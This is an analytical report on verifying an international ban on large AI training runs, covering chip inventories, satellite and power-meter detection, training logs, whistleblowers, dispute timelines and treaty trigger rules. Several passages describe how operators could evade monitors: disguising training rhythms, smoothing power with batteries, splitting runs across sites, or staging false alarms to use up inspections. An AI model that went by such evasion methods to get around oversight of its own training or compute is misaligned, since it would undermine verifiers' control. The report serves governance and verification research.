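Missing chips need not mean secret training. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Smuggled chips can do ordinary commercial work that the agreement would allow, but their owners would still have reason to keep them off any register. Since large gaps in the register would appear whether or not anyone was training in secret, a gap has a likelihood ratio close to one. American analysts overlooked this when they assumed that Iraq still had the old chemical weapons it could not account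 for.

A gap that opened after the agreement began would be better evidence, because monitors could be tracking each new chip by then. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes that inspectors check the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction.

A government could instead divert chips before the agreement starts. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a scenario, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which the United States and China act to delay the creation of superhuman AI. In a supplement, the group estimates that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation".

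The group gives this range an 80 per cent chance of being right, assuming that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. Its members had different intuitions about covert projects and say they remain very uncertain. The same share of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000. A diversion on that scale might well leave ambiguous evidence, such as gaps in the inventory, odd purchases and a few worried employees, so American analysts could have many anomalies and still not be sure.

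### Buildings seen from above

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, so it needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits in about 2,000 square metres, but it needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with many of them stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

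The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This is a single analysis based on public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records could help to confirm what a satellite has found, because data centres draw power steadily day and night, but many other sites do too. Researchers estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and most have nothing to do with secret training. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which draw far more than that. Smelters, paper mills and university campuses can have similar loads.

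The survey concludes that monitors cannot rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government is actively hiding it, though a site at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. A search of satellite images that finds nothing should therefore considerably reduce the suspicion that a 100,000-chip site exists, but hardly affect the suspicion of a 1,000-chip one. Whether the smaller site matters depends on the ban's threshold. At its rated speed, it could break a ban set at 10^25 operations within two months, but it would be too slow to break one set at 10^27.

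Even photographs from inside a data centre cannot show what it is for, because racks of chips look the same whatever they are computing. At al-Kibar, by contrast, photographs from inside the building showed a reactor.

### A power cycle about once a second

Once monitors know about a building, they can measure its electricity use in much more detail. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a preprint from October, tests whether monitors could distinguish training from inference using a meter on a site's main supply. The monitors would own the meter, so they would not have to trust the operator's chips or staff.

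In a large training run, thousands of chips usually work in step. Each chip calculates its share of the next adjustment to the model, which takes a lot of power. Then the chips exchange their results, and their power draw falls by about 30 per cent until the next step begins. In the study's model of training, this cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, and the whole site's power consumption rises and falls with it. Inference usually has no shared rhythm, because users' requests start and finish at different times.

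The rhythm of a training run drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, and overheating or network congestion can slow chips down. A simple test that looked for a fixed rhythm caught 98 per cent of simulated runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 per cent when it typically wandered by 0.4 cycles a second. The researchers therefore borrowed a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a wandering signal.

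The method cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces, each 16 seconds long. In each piece it measures how far every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second stands out from the rest. It then looks for the path from piece to piece that gives the highest score:

score = (total strength along the path − penalties for jumps in frequency) ÷ number of pieces

A real training rhythm changes slowly, so a path that follows it picks up a strong signal in every piece and incurs few penalties. In the readings from inference, a path can pick up strong signals only by jumping between random fluctuations, and the penalties cancel much of the gain.

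The researchers set the alarm to go off in 1 per cent of five-minute windows from simulated sites with no large training run. At that setting, the test detected training in at least 96 per cent of windows if the operator was not trying to hide it. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to about a third.

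A 1 per cent false-alarm rate sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute windows. An innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day, so one flagged window would be poor grounds for an accusation. To judge a longer period, the researchers kept a running total that starts at one. For each window they worked out *p*, the chance that an innocent site would score at least as high, and multiplied the total by

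1 ÷ (2√*p*)

An ordinary window, with a *p* of 0.5, multiplies the total by 0.7. A window that looks more suspicious than all 5,000 innocent ones in the comparison set multiplies it by 35. The alarm goes off when the total passes 1,000, so two such windows at the start would trigger it. If innocent windows vary independently, the chance of a false alarm at an innocent site stays below 0.1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts. In 2,000 simulated days at innocent sites, the test raised three false alarms, which is close to that limit.

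Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways in which an operator might disguise a run, and most made little difference. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows, but the running total still caught 87 per cent of those runs within a day. In an experiment with a very small model, that disguise required 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. Nobody knows whether the largest models would need as much extra computing, or whether an operator could find a better disguise.

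All these detection rates come from simulated electricity readings. The researchers had no measurements from a real site with many chips, because companies keep such data private. They based the simulated training on published measurements of power use, but they designed the simulated inference themselves and have not checked it against real readings. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, the false-alarm rates could be much higher than 1 and 0.1 per cent.

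Their own results show how this might happen, because the test detects a rhythm and other work can have one too. The researchers simulated five loads that do not train a model, including a chip's power controller switching up and down, a scientific program with a repeating cycle, and inference requests arriving at regular intervals. They then applied three classification rules that used more features of the readings than the basic test does. Every rule labelled each load as training at least 97 per cent of the time.

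The chance of a day-long alarm is 87 per cent at a site hiding a run with the best disguise and 0.1 per cent at the simulated inference sites, a likelihood ratio of 870. Such an alarm would raise a 10 per cent suspicion that a site is hiding a run to 99 per cent. But suppose that one compliant site in 20 runs something that always sets off the alarm. The false-alarm rate would then be about 5 per cent, the likelihood ratio would fall to 17, and the alarm would raise the suspicion only to 65 per cent.

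Permitted training causes a similar problem. The simulated innocent sites ran a few small training jobs in the background, and the researchers set the alarm to allow for them, but a larger job within the legal limit could still set it off. To tell whether a run exceeds the limit, monitors would have to know how much computation it used, and a power meter gives only a loose bound on that amount if the operator is trying to mislead them.

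Monitors could at least look again, because a training cycle continues for as long as the run does, whereas the Vela flash lasted less than a second. If an operator blamed another program for the cycle, they could stop that program while monitors watched whether the cycle disappeared. Gravitational-wave observatories keep lists of the regular signals that their own equipment produces, and Kimpson and colleagues suggest a similar list for each data centre. They also cite a study in which a much faster probe, on the cable to a single chip, distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, but monitors would need access to the machines to use such a probe.

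### Records of what the chips did

Inspectors found uranium particles at Turquzabad after Iran had cleaned the warehouse, and North Korea's plutonium contained evidence of when it was purified. AI training leaves no such residue, because it produces a file that its owner can copy, move or delete, and the chips are unchanged and can be used for other work. Testing the AI products a company sells would not reveal a model it keeps to itself. Unless someone records what the chips are doing during training, inspectors who arrive a year later may have little to examine.

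Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of record. Security features inside the chips could produce signed certificates of the code and data behind each result, or separate devices could log a random sample of the data passing between chips. Monitors would compare either record with the operator's declaration, using computers that both sides trusted and that would not reveal the operator's secrets. They could also rerun random portions of the declared work to see whether the results matched.

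An honest operator's results might not match exactly when a computation is repeated. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and chips that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time. Operators can avoid this by fixing the order or by using whole numbers. Otherwise, monitors have to accept small differences.

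Checking the total amount of work is also imprecise. If declared work took longer than it should have, the chips might have been doing other work too, or the software might have been inefficient. At a site with 100,000 chips, an uncertainty of 5 per cent would equal the output of 5,000 chips. Baker and colleagues therefore think checks from outside the chip suit an agreement that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

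The certificates would avoid that imprecision only if monitors could trust the chips. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this kind of security. A strange or missing record could therefore mean cheating, a fault or an intruder. The most thorough devices for logging traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the surrounding hardware.

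### People who know

Building a leading AI model takes many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors named in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google's paper on its Gemini models. These lists probably omit many people who built or maintained the data centres. Any of these contributors might report a violation or accidentally reveal one in an interview. But a government could restrict a secret training run to a few trusted people, and it may need fewer as AI systems do more of the work.

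An employee may know about a large training run without knowing whether the company has declared it. Baker and colleagues propose letting staff see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet monitors regularly in person. This would make it easier to report real violations and could prevent some mistaken reports. Monitors would still have to check what they heard, because an informant like Curveball could mislead them. A whistleblower who named a building, a date or a file would give inspectors something to check.

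### Putting the signals together

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six "layers": security features on chips, devices on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify an agreement largely on its own. Together the layers would have to answer four questions:

- Did the chips do the work that the operator declared?
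- Did that work obey the rules?
- Did the declared chips do anything else?
- Are there other chips that nobody declared?

A violator would exploit the question that monitors are worst at answering, so a monitoring system is only about as reliable as its answer to that question.

The hardest question is likely to be whether there are hidden sites, because power meters and network devices work only at sites that monitors already know about. Engineers cannot yet reliably build chips that block undeclared work. Without such chips, monitors would have to find hidden sites through chip inventories, informants and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a determined government could evade them.

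Several signals can together reveal a hidden data centre without showing that anyone broke the agreement. Suppose a company smuggles in chips and uses them for inference in an unmarked building. Monitors might find a gap in the chip inventory, cooling towers in a satellite image, an unusual electricity bill and a nervous employee. If each signal is five times as likely at a hidden data centre as at an ordinary building, and the signals are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 625. The monitors would be right to conclude that the building is a hidden data centre. But if only a quarter of hidden data centres train models above the limit, the chance that this one does is still about 25 per cent. To raise that chance, monitors would need evidence of what the chips were doing, such as a meter reading, a log or a witness who had worked on the training run.

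As with Syria's reactor, though, the purpose of a hidden site need not matter legally. Baker and colleagues would require owners to declare large chip clusters and how they use them. A hidden data centre large enough to require declaration would then be a violation whatever it was computing.

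## How long an AI compliance finding would take

No government has had to judge whether another broke an agreement on AI training, so any estimate of how long that would take has to be based on other disputes. The estimate here assumes a ban on undeclared training runs above a set size. It also assumes that monitors have power meters at declared sites and the right to request visits elsewhere, and that an international board like the IAEA's decides whether a party has broken the rules. These assumptions are optimistic, because no such inspectorate or board exists.

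The clock starts at the first anomaly, which could take one of these forms:

- **A metered site.** The operator of a declared data centre says its chips only answer users' requests, but the power meter picks up a cycle like that of a training run.
- **An unexplained building.** Satellite images and electricity records show an undeclared building that draws a lot of power day and night.
- **A whistleblower.** An engineer tells the monitors that her employer is training a model it has not declared.

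The table gives a fast and a slow duration for each stage, rounded to whole months.

| Stage | Low, in months | High, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Metered site: corroboration | 1 (US agencies after the Vela flash) | 5 (North Korea's plutonium, July to November 1992) |
| Metered site: interpretation | 2 (IAEA on Iraq's aluminium tubes) | 8 (White House panel on the Vela flash) |
| Building: corroboration | 2 (Syria, from the American briefing to the inspectors' visit) | 7 (Iran's delay in admitting inspectors to two sites in 2020) |
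| Building: interpretation | 2 (IAEA on the tubes) | 35 (Syria, from the visit to the "very likely" judgement) |
| Whistleblower: corroboration | 6 (Curveball's story, once investigators were in Iraq) | 15 (Iran, from the exiles' report on Natanz to the IAEA's list of breaches) |
| Whistleblower: interpretation | 2 (IAEA on the tubes) | 18 (US agencies on the tubes) |
| All three: political confirmation | 2 (North Korea, 1993) | 22 (Iran, 2003 to 2005) |

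The totals are 5 to 35 months for the metered site, 6 to 64 for the building and 10 to 55 for the whistleblower. The high totals assume that every stage goes badly, which is unlikely in any one case. The low totals assume that the accused government lets monitors in, as Iraq did in 2002.

At the metered site, the alarm would probably come quickly or not at all. Against the best disguise, Kimpson and colleagues' test flagged 44 per cent of the 200 runs within an hour, but would have missed 25 of them however long the monitoring lasted. An operator could also put a battery between the chips and the meter to smooth out the cycle. A second meter on the battery would still detect the cycle, because the battery would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. But the battery alone would prove little, since an honest operator might install one to protect the electricity grid.

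The building is harder to interpret. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, but computing per watt multiplies by about 1.6 each year. After three years at that rate, new chips could do the same work on about 32 megawatts. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) concludes that a state cannot reliably learn in detail what another is computing without its cooperation. Monitors would therefore need to visit, and a government that refused could drag the case out as Iran and Syria did. But a building goes up before its chips start work, so monitors may notice it before any training begins.

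The whistleblower's case starts slowly because monitors have to check her credibility as well as her story. The table assumes that they start these checks immediately. Curveball's lie lasted more than four years because nobody started checking him promptly.

### How much an alarm proves

How long corroboration takes depends partly on how much the first signal proves. Assume that 1 per cent of metered sites are hiding a training run, a figure chosen only for illustration. Out of 10,000 sites, 100 would be cheating, and the meter test would flag 87 of them within a day even if they all used the best disguise. It would also flag about 10 of the 9,900 honest sites, because its false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent:

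P(cheating if flagged) = 87 ÷ (87 + 10) ≈ 90 per cent

Now assume that 2 per cent of honest sites run something that imitates training and always sets off the alarm. This figure is also an assumption. Kimpson and colleagues name several such loads, including large batches of offline inference, but nobody has measured how common they are. The 9,900 honest sites would then produce about 208 false alarms:

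P(cheating if flagged) = 87 ÷ (87 + 208) ≈ 30 per cent

To get back to 90 per cent, monitors would need further, independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 21. Stopping the program that the operator blames might not provide it, because a cheating operator could pause the hidden run at the same time. Rerunning the declared work on trusted chips would be a better test, because it would show whether the declared program produces that cycle.

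The test's running total shrinks while a site behaves normally, so after a few weeks it would be far too low for the test to react to a new run. Monitors would have to restart the test regularly, and each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. If they restarted it every day at 500 sites, they could get about 180 false alarms a year. If five of those sites (1 per cent) began a hidden run in that year, the test would catch about four of them.

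Monitors could fix much of this by requiring a higher total before the alarm goes off. Raising the threshold from 1,000 to 100,000 should cut false alarms to about two a year, if the readings behave as they do in the simulations. An undisguised training run would take only about ten minutes longer to reach the higher threshold, but a well-disguised one would take longer still and might never reach it. Loads that imitate training would still set off the alarm.

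### Whether a finding can come before the run ends

A finding is most useful while the run is still going, before anyone can copy the finished model. In Epoch AI's records, training took 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3. Those records stop in mid-2025.

Suppose a run lasts 90 days and the alarm goes off on the first. If corroboration and interpretation take 30 days together, which is faster than the table's low figures, 60 days remain for political confirmation. A simple assumption is that the length of this stage is exponentially distributed, which means that the board is as likely to decide on any one day as on any other, however long it has already waited. For a mean length *m*,

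P(decision within *t* days) = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

If a decision takes 30 days on average, the chance of reaching one within the remaining 60 days is 86 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if it takes a year on average. If the run uses the best disguise, the test has an 87 per cent chance of flagging it, which lowers these figures to 75 and 13 per cent.

| Length of run | Technical work | Chance of a finding during the run, if the political stage averages 30 days | The same, if it averages a year |
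|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30 days | 75% | 13% |
| 90 days | 90 days | 0% | 0% |
| 8.6 months | 30 days | 87% | 41% |
| 8.6 months | 90 days | 87% | 33% |

The table's low estimate for technical work at a metered site is 90 days. At that speed, monitors would finish their analysis on the day the run ended.

Longer training runs would help inspectors. Epoch AI estimates that the length of the leading runs has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and that developers would do better to wait for improved chips and methods than to start a run longer than 8.6 months (range 6.1 to 14.2). It expects runs to reach that limit around May 2027 (range August 2025 to September 2029). But the largest runs in early 2025 lasted no longer than those in 2023, and *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* argues that two assumptions of the model behind the limit are false.

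A violator has to choose between a short run and a small site. Training Grok 3 took about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. At the H100's rated speed, a hidden site with 100,000 chips could match that in about 20 days, and one with 10,000 chips would need about 200. The larger site is much easier to find, but even the shortest dispute in the table would last longer than its run. If monitors noticed the smaller site early, they might just reach a finding before its run ended.

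### What a delay is worth in AI progress

A delay of months matters more when AI improves faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied the AI company Anthropic from the inside in 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that pace, a six-month dispute would allow as much progress as 12 months at the old rate, or about 8 to 18 months across the range.

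According to Epoch AI, the best models whose files anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026. On its capabilities index, that gap is about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The fastest finding in the table took five months, which would be long enough for slightly more than that much progress.

These conversions are rough. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) adds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. METR also tracks the length of task that AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed that data and found that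 the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation. However, the task lengths themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is therefore safer to estimate how much faster AI will be after a delay than what it will be able to do.

The writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such trends overstate progress on real work. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, and says that from June to October, the length of tasks OpenAI's systems could reliably complete in practice grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. If he is right, a delay matters less than the METR figures suggest.

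These figures are also all for companies with huge numbers of chips. A hidden project with far fewer would gain less in the same time, though how much less depends on the violator. In Gan's model, the follower's secret work takes 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as much computing power as the leader, so even a finding reached in five months would come too late.

How much a dispute matters also depends on when it happens. In Gan's scenario, a leader at full speed takes about 15 months to get halfway from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and about 3 months to cover the other half. These numbers are illustrative, but if progress accelerates like this, a three-month dispute could be harmless at the start of that period and decisive at the end.

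### What could make disputes faster or slower

Continuous data would be the main advantage for monitors of AI training. A power meter or a log of chip activity produces new evidence every few minutes, so monitors could settle many factual disputes while the training run continued.

AI systems could also read those records much faster than people can. But even if they made corroboration and interpretation instant, the political stage would still take 2 to 22 months. Daley adds that the same analysis can reveal things the agreement was never meant to disclose, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing supply is. A government that fears this will give the analysts less data.

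METR's staff spent 11 weeks on an inquiry at Anthropic, even though the company had invited them and they had access to training data, results from unreleased models and interviews with employees. They worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its report a week later. METR was asking why progress had sped up, which is a harder question than whether a particular run took place, so a compliance inquiry could be quicker. But METR said its view of what might slow future progress changed several times during the work.

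Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, because publishing it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore had to take METR's word for much of its conclusion, as NATO members had to take Washington's word on the 9M729. A government accused by a rival would probably protect its companies' secrets more strictly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal, acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information.

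Governments could also argue about whether a run exceeded the limit. Daley asks how to count a run that a developer spreads over several companies or countries, and when better training methods make a limit on computation obsolete. If a developer split a run among ten sites, each below the threshold, monitors could measure every site correctly and still have to prove that the ten were training one model. A threshold that the parties read differently would give the accused a legal defence as well as a factual one, unlike the rule that settled the Krasnoyarsk case.

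The lack of an inspectorate could cause the longest delay. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that experts disagree about whether chips with built-in verification could ever work between rival states, with estimates ranging from about two years of work to never. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Seismologists worked for two decades on the design of the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban, and Daley thinks that would be too long for AI. If a dispute arose before the tools existed, the accuser and the accused would first have to agree on who should examine the evidence.

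### Whether weapons cases are a fair guide

These durations may not apply to AI, which differs from missiles and plutonium in ways that could make a finding faster or slower. There are two reasons to think the estimates are too long. Monitors who can take a new reading the next day should corroborate a signal faster than the inspectors who waited for access to Syria. The estimates also draw only on famous cases, which tend to be slow.

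Other differences suggest that arms control timelines are too short as estimates for AI. The same chips can do legal and forbidden work, and companies would hold most of the evidence, so monitors might have to deal with a government and a business that wanted different things. Daley calls the arms control analogy "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear agreements rested on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, whereas a country that expected a permanent lead in AI would have much more to gain by stalling until its training run was finished.

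The objection is strongest for corroboration at a metered site, where the one to five months in the table could shrink to days, and weakest for political confirmation. Governments had enough evidence on Iran but delayed for 22 months to protect a negotiation, and governments that wanted to preserve an AI agreement would have the same reason to wait.

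## Rules agreed in advance to shorten disputes over AI compliance

If the weapons cases are a guide, a board's decision in a dispute over AI training could come 2 to 22 months after the technical work is finished. Governments can shorten that wait by agreeing in advance on triggers, which are conditions that set off an inspection, a restriction or a penalty without a new political decision. The 2015 Iran deal included two attempts at this, a 24-day limit on access disputes and the snapback of sanctions.

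### Five choices in a trigger

Negotiators first have to choose the condition that activates the trigger. "Country A has not let inspectors into this building by Friday" is a much better condition than "Country A has trained an illegal model", because the parties will be arguing about whether the model is illegal or was trained at all. The IAEA's Board dealt with North Korea in 51 days in 1993 because it only had to decide a question of the first kind, whether the country had let inspectors in.

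Someone then has to certify that the condition has occurred. If the accuser does this, it can abuse the rule. If both sides must agree, the accused can block it, as the Soviet Union could in the Standing Consultative Commission. An independent technical staff avoids both problems, but it has to be good enough for both sides to believe its findings. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

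Each step also needs a deadline, which should run from an event that the accused cannot postpone. The parties must agree on what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. If nothing happens by default, a government can stall simply by prolonging the talks.

Finally, the rule should specify how the consequence ends, whether on a fixed date or when a named body confirms a particular fact. Governments will accept a restriction more readily if they know how it can end.

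### Two inspection rules with opposite defaults

Two treaties from the 1990s show how much the default outcome of a vote matters. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The accuser and the accused cannot vote.

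The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBTO, 2023) also provides for on-site inspections, but at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council must vote to start one.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A member's request | A member's request |
| Council's deadline | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| If the Council cannot agree | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
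| Arrival and access | At least 12 hours' notice; access within 108 hours of arrival | Arrival within 6 days of the request |
| Maximum length | 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more | 60 days, which the Council can extend by up to 70 |

An abstention therefore helps the accuser under the chemical weapons rule and the accused under the test-ban rule. The IAEA Board's June 2025 motion on Iran passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Scaled to the Board's 35 members, the test-ban rule would have required 21 votes in favour, so the motion would have fallen two short. Under the chemical weapons rule, it would have passed unless 27 members voted against it, and only three did.

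The test-ban treaty changes its default once an inspection has begun. The inspection team reports within 25 days after the inspection is approved, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the Council votes to end it.

### Why nobody has used either

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the rule was written to make one almost impossible to block. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, governments do not request one when a great power backs the suspected violator. That power could not get enough votes to stop the inspection, but it could retaliate against the accuser or protect the violator afterwards.

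The convention's procedures probably discourage accusers as well. The request must include the information behind the suspicion, which may expose an intelligence source. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the accused state has up to 36 hours to bring the team to the site and can spend another 72 negotiating the site's boundary, which makes up the 108 hours in the table. It can also cover sensitive equipment and switch off computer displays. If the inspectors find nothing, a guilty state can say that they have cleared it, and the Council can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs.

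*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in April 2018, when they bombed Syria a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. If they had made the request the day after the attack, inspectors could have been inside a suspected site under the convention's deadlines at about the time the missiles landed. But Syria might have refused, and the accusers would then have had the same problem as before, a clear violation and no response to it.

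Inspections under the test-ban treaty are unavailable for a different reason. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine have not, including the United States, China, and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. Any one of the 44 can therefore block inspections. No government could demand a visit to Lop Nor after the 2020 tremors, and by the time the United States made its accusation, the short-lived radioactive gases that inspectors look for would have decayed anyway.

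An AI agreement could avoid the ratification problem by starting with the two countries that matter most. It could avoid the accusation problem by using the "automatic compute-anomaly triggers" that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose. These would start an inspection when monitoring of AI computing found something unexplained, without any state having to accuse another. The proposal leaves open how sensitive the triggers should be.

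### What the AI proposals say

The most detailed proposal is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a non-profit that thinks AI much more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents.

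Under the treaty, an accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the treaty's Executive Council approves a challenge inspection, the government must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. These searches would not stop anyone from sending a model out over the internet, a possibility the inspection article does not mention.

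The draft also presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove the purpose of an illegal run.

The weak point is the Council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China and would act by consensus. The researchers say they modelled their inspections on the chemical weapons rule, but they reversed its default, so China could veto an inspection in China and the United States could veto one at home. The Council would also need consensus to find a violation, as the Standing Consultative Commission did. The accused government would have to meet deadlines, but the Council would have none for reaching a decision.

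Enforcement depends less on the Council. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, the draft lets any member take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and air strikes. Except in an emergency, these should be a last resort after sanctions and appeals to the UN Security Council. A government that acts must state publicly what would make it stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action, but again needs consensus to rule against it. So if Beijing blocked an inspection, Washington would be left with measures it could take alone, from trade restrictions to bombing, and with less evidence than an inspection might have provided.

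Other parts of the draft treaty have better defaults. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so a run cannot start if they disagree. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body can lower the training limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. This emergency rule lets officials act in time without giving them lasting power, and negotiators could extend it to inspections and pauses.

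Daley's August 2026 proposal is less specific. He calls for a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences but gives no deadlines. A jointly run secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access if they did not match. Daley would let the inspected government check what the monitors had collected, kept and passed on, which should make automatic inspections easier to accept. He also wants joint tests of the monitoring tools before the parties' negotiating positions harden. The parties could then set a trigger's threshold from measured error rates, before either knew which side it would inconvenience.

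### An example: pausing one cluster

A pause is a useful first consequence because it stops the violator's progress while inspectors work. The schedule below is an invented example for the metered site from the previous section, assuming it has 20,000 H100-equivalents.

| Days after the alarm | What happens | If it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The secretariat confirms that the meter's running total has passed the agreed threshold and tells both governments | – |
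| 2 | The host government names the program that caused the cycle | The pause begins at once |
| 2–5 | Inspectors rerun part of that program on trusted chips and compare the power readings | If the government denies access, the pause begins at once |
| 5 | If the readings do not match, the operator saves its work and stops the cluster, unless three quarters of the board vote against this | The secretariat reports a refusal to pause |
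| 5–19 | Inspectors examine logs and interview staff | If the government denies access, the 14 days stop counting |
| 19 | The pause ends, unless a majority of the board votes to extend it | – |

In the first five days, the secretariat only has to establish that the meter raised an alarm and that the operator's explanation did not reproduce the readings. The question of whether the operator broke the agreement can wait. Monitors could use the same meter to check that the operator had paused, since a cluster draws far less power when it stops computing. If the operator kept going, the dispute would be about whether the chips were running, which is easier to settle than what they had computed.

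If the alarm went off on the first day of a 90-day run, the operator would have completed about 7 per cent of the run when the pause began. Without a pause, and assuming as in the previous section that technical work takes 30 days, the operator would have completed a third before the board began to deliberate. A violator could still use other sites and continue research that needs few chips, so a pause would only partly stop its progress towards breakout.

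Pausing the chips would also preserve evidence, but inspectors would need to copy the records and seal the saved work before the pause began, because an operator could delete both. The chemical weapons rules on access would need to be changed, since they let the inspected state log off its computers, and the evidence in a data centre is on those computers.

The operator could keep serving customers from other sites, but some customers would lose service. A milder first step would be to limit traffic between groups of chips. This would hinder training more than serving customers, because many models need only a small group of chips to answer users. Engineers would have to test whether such a limit could stop training without ruining legitimate work.

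This schedule would not suit the other two kinds of anomaly. An unexplained building has no meter to confirm a pause, so the automatic step would have to be a visit. A whistleblower's report should also lead to a visit first, but a person would need to judge whether it was specific enough to check. Curveball gave detailed reports of Iraqi laboratories that did not exist, and a rule that imposed penalties because of detail alone would have punished Iraq for them.

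### False and provoked alarms

Any automatic rule will sometimes penalise an innocent operator. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a 14-day pause of the cluster in the example would cost about $13 million. If every false alarm in the previous section's estimate for 500 sites led to a full pause, the yearly cost would be about $2.4 billion with the low threshold and $27 million with the high one. Most false alarms should end earlier, when inspectors reproduce the cycle from the operator's own program. They could then add the program to the site's list of known signals so it would not cause another pause. The parties could also compensate operators whom inspectors clear.

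A rival might cause an alarm on purpose. Just before a competitor's important product launch, it could break into the competitor's systems and run a program that imitates training, or persuade someone to make a false report. Because the MIRI draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, a violator could also stage suspicious activity at innocent sites until the inspectors had used up their visits, then begin the real run elsewhere. It could also use harmless tests to learn what sets off the alarm, much as India learned in 1995 what American satellites could detect.

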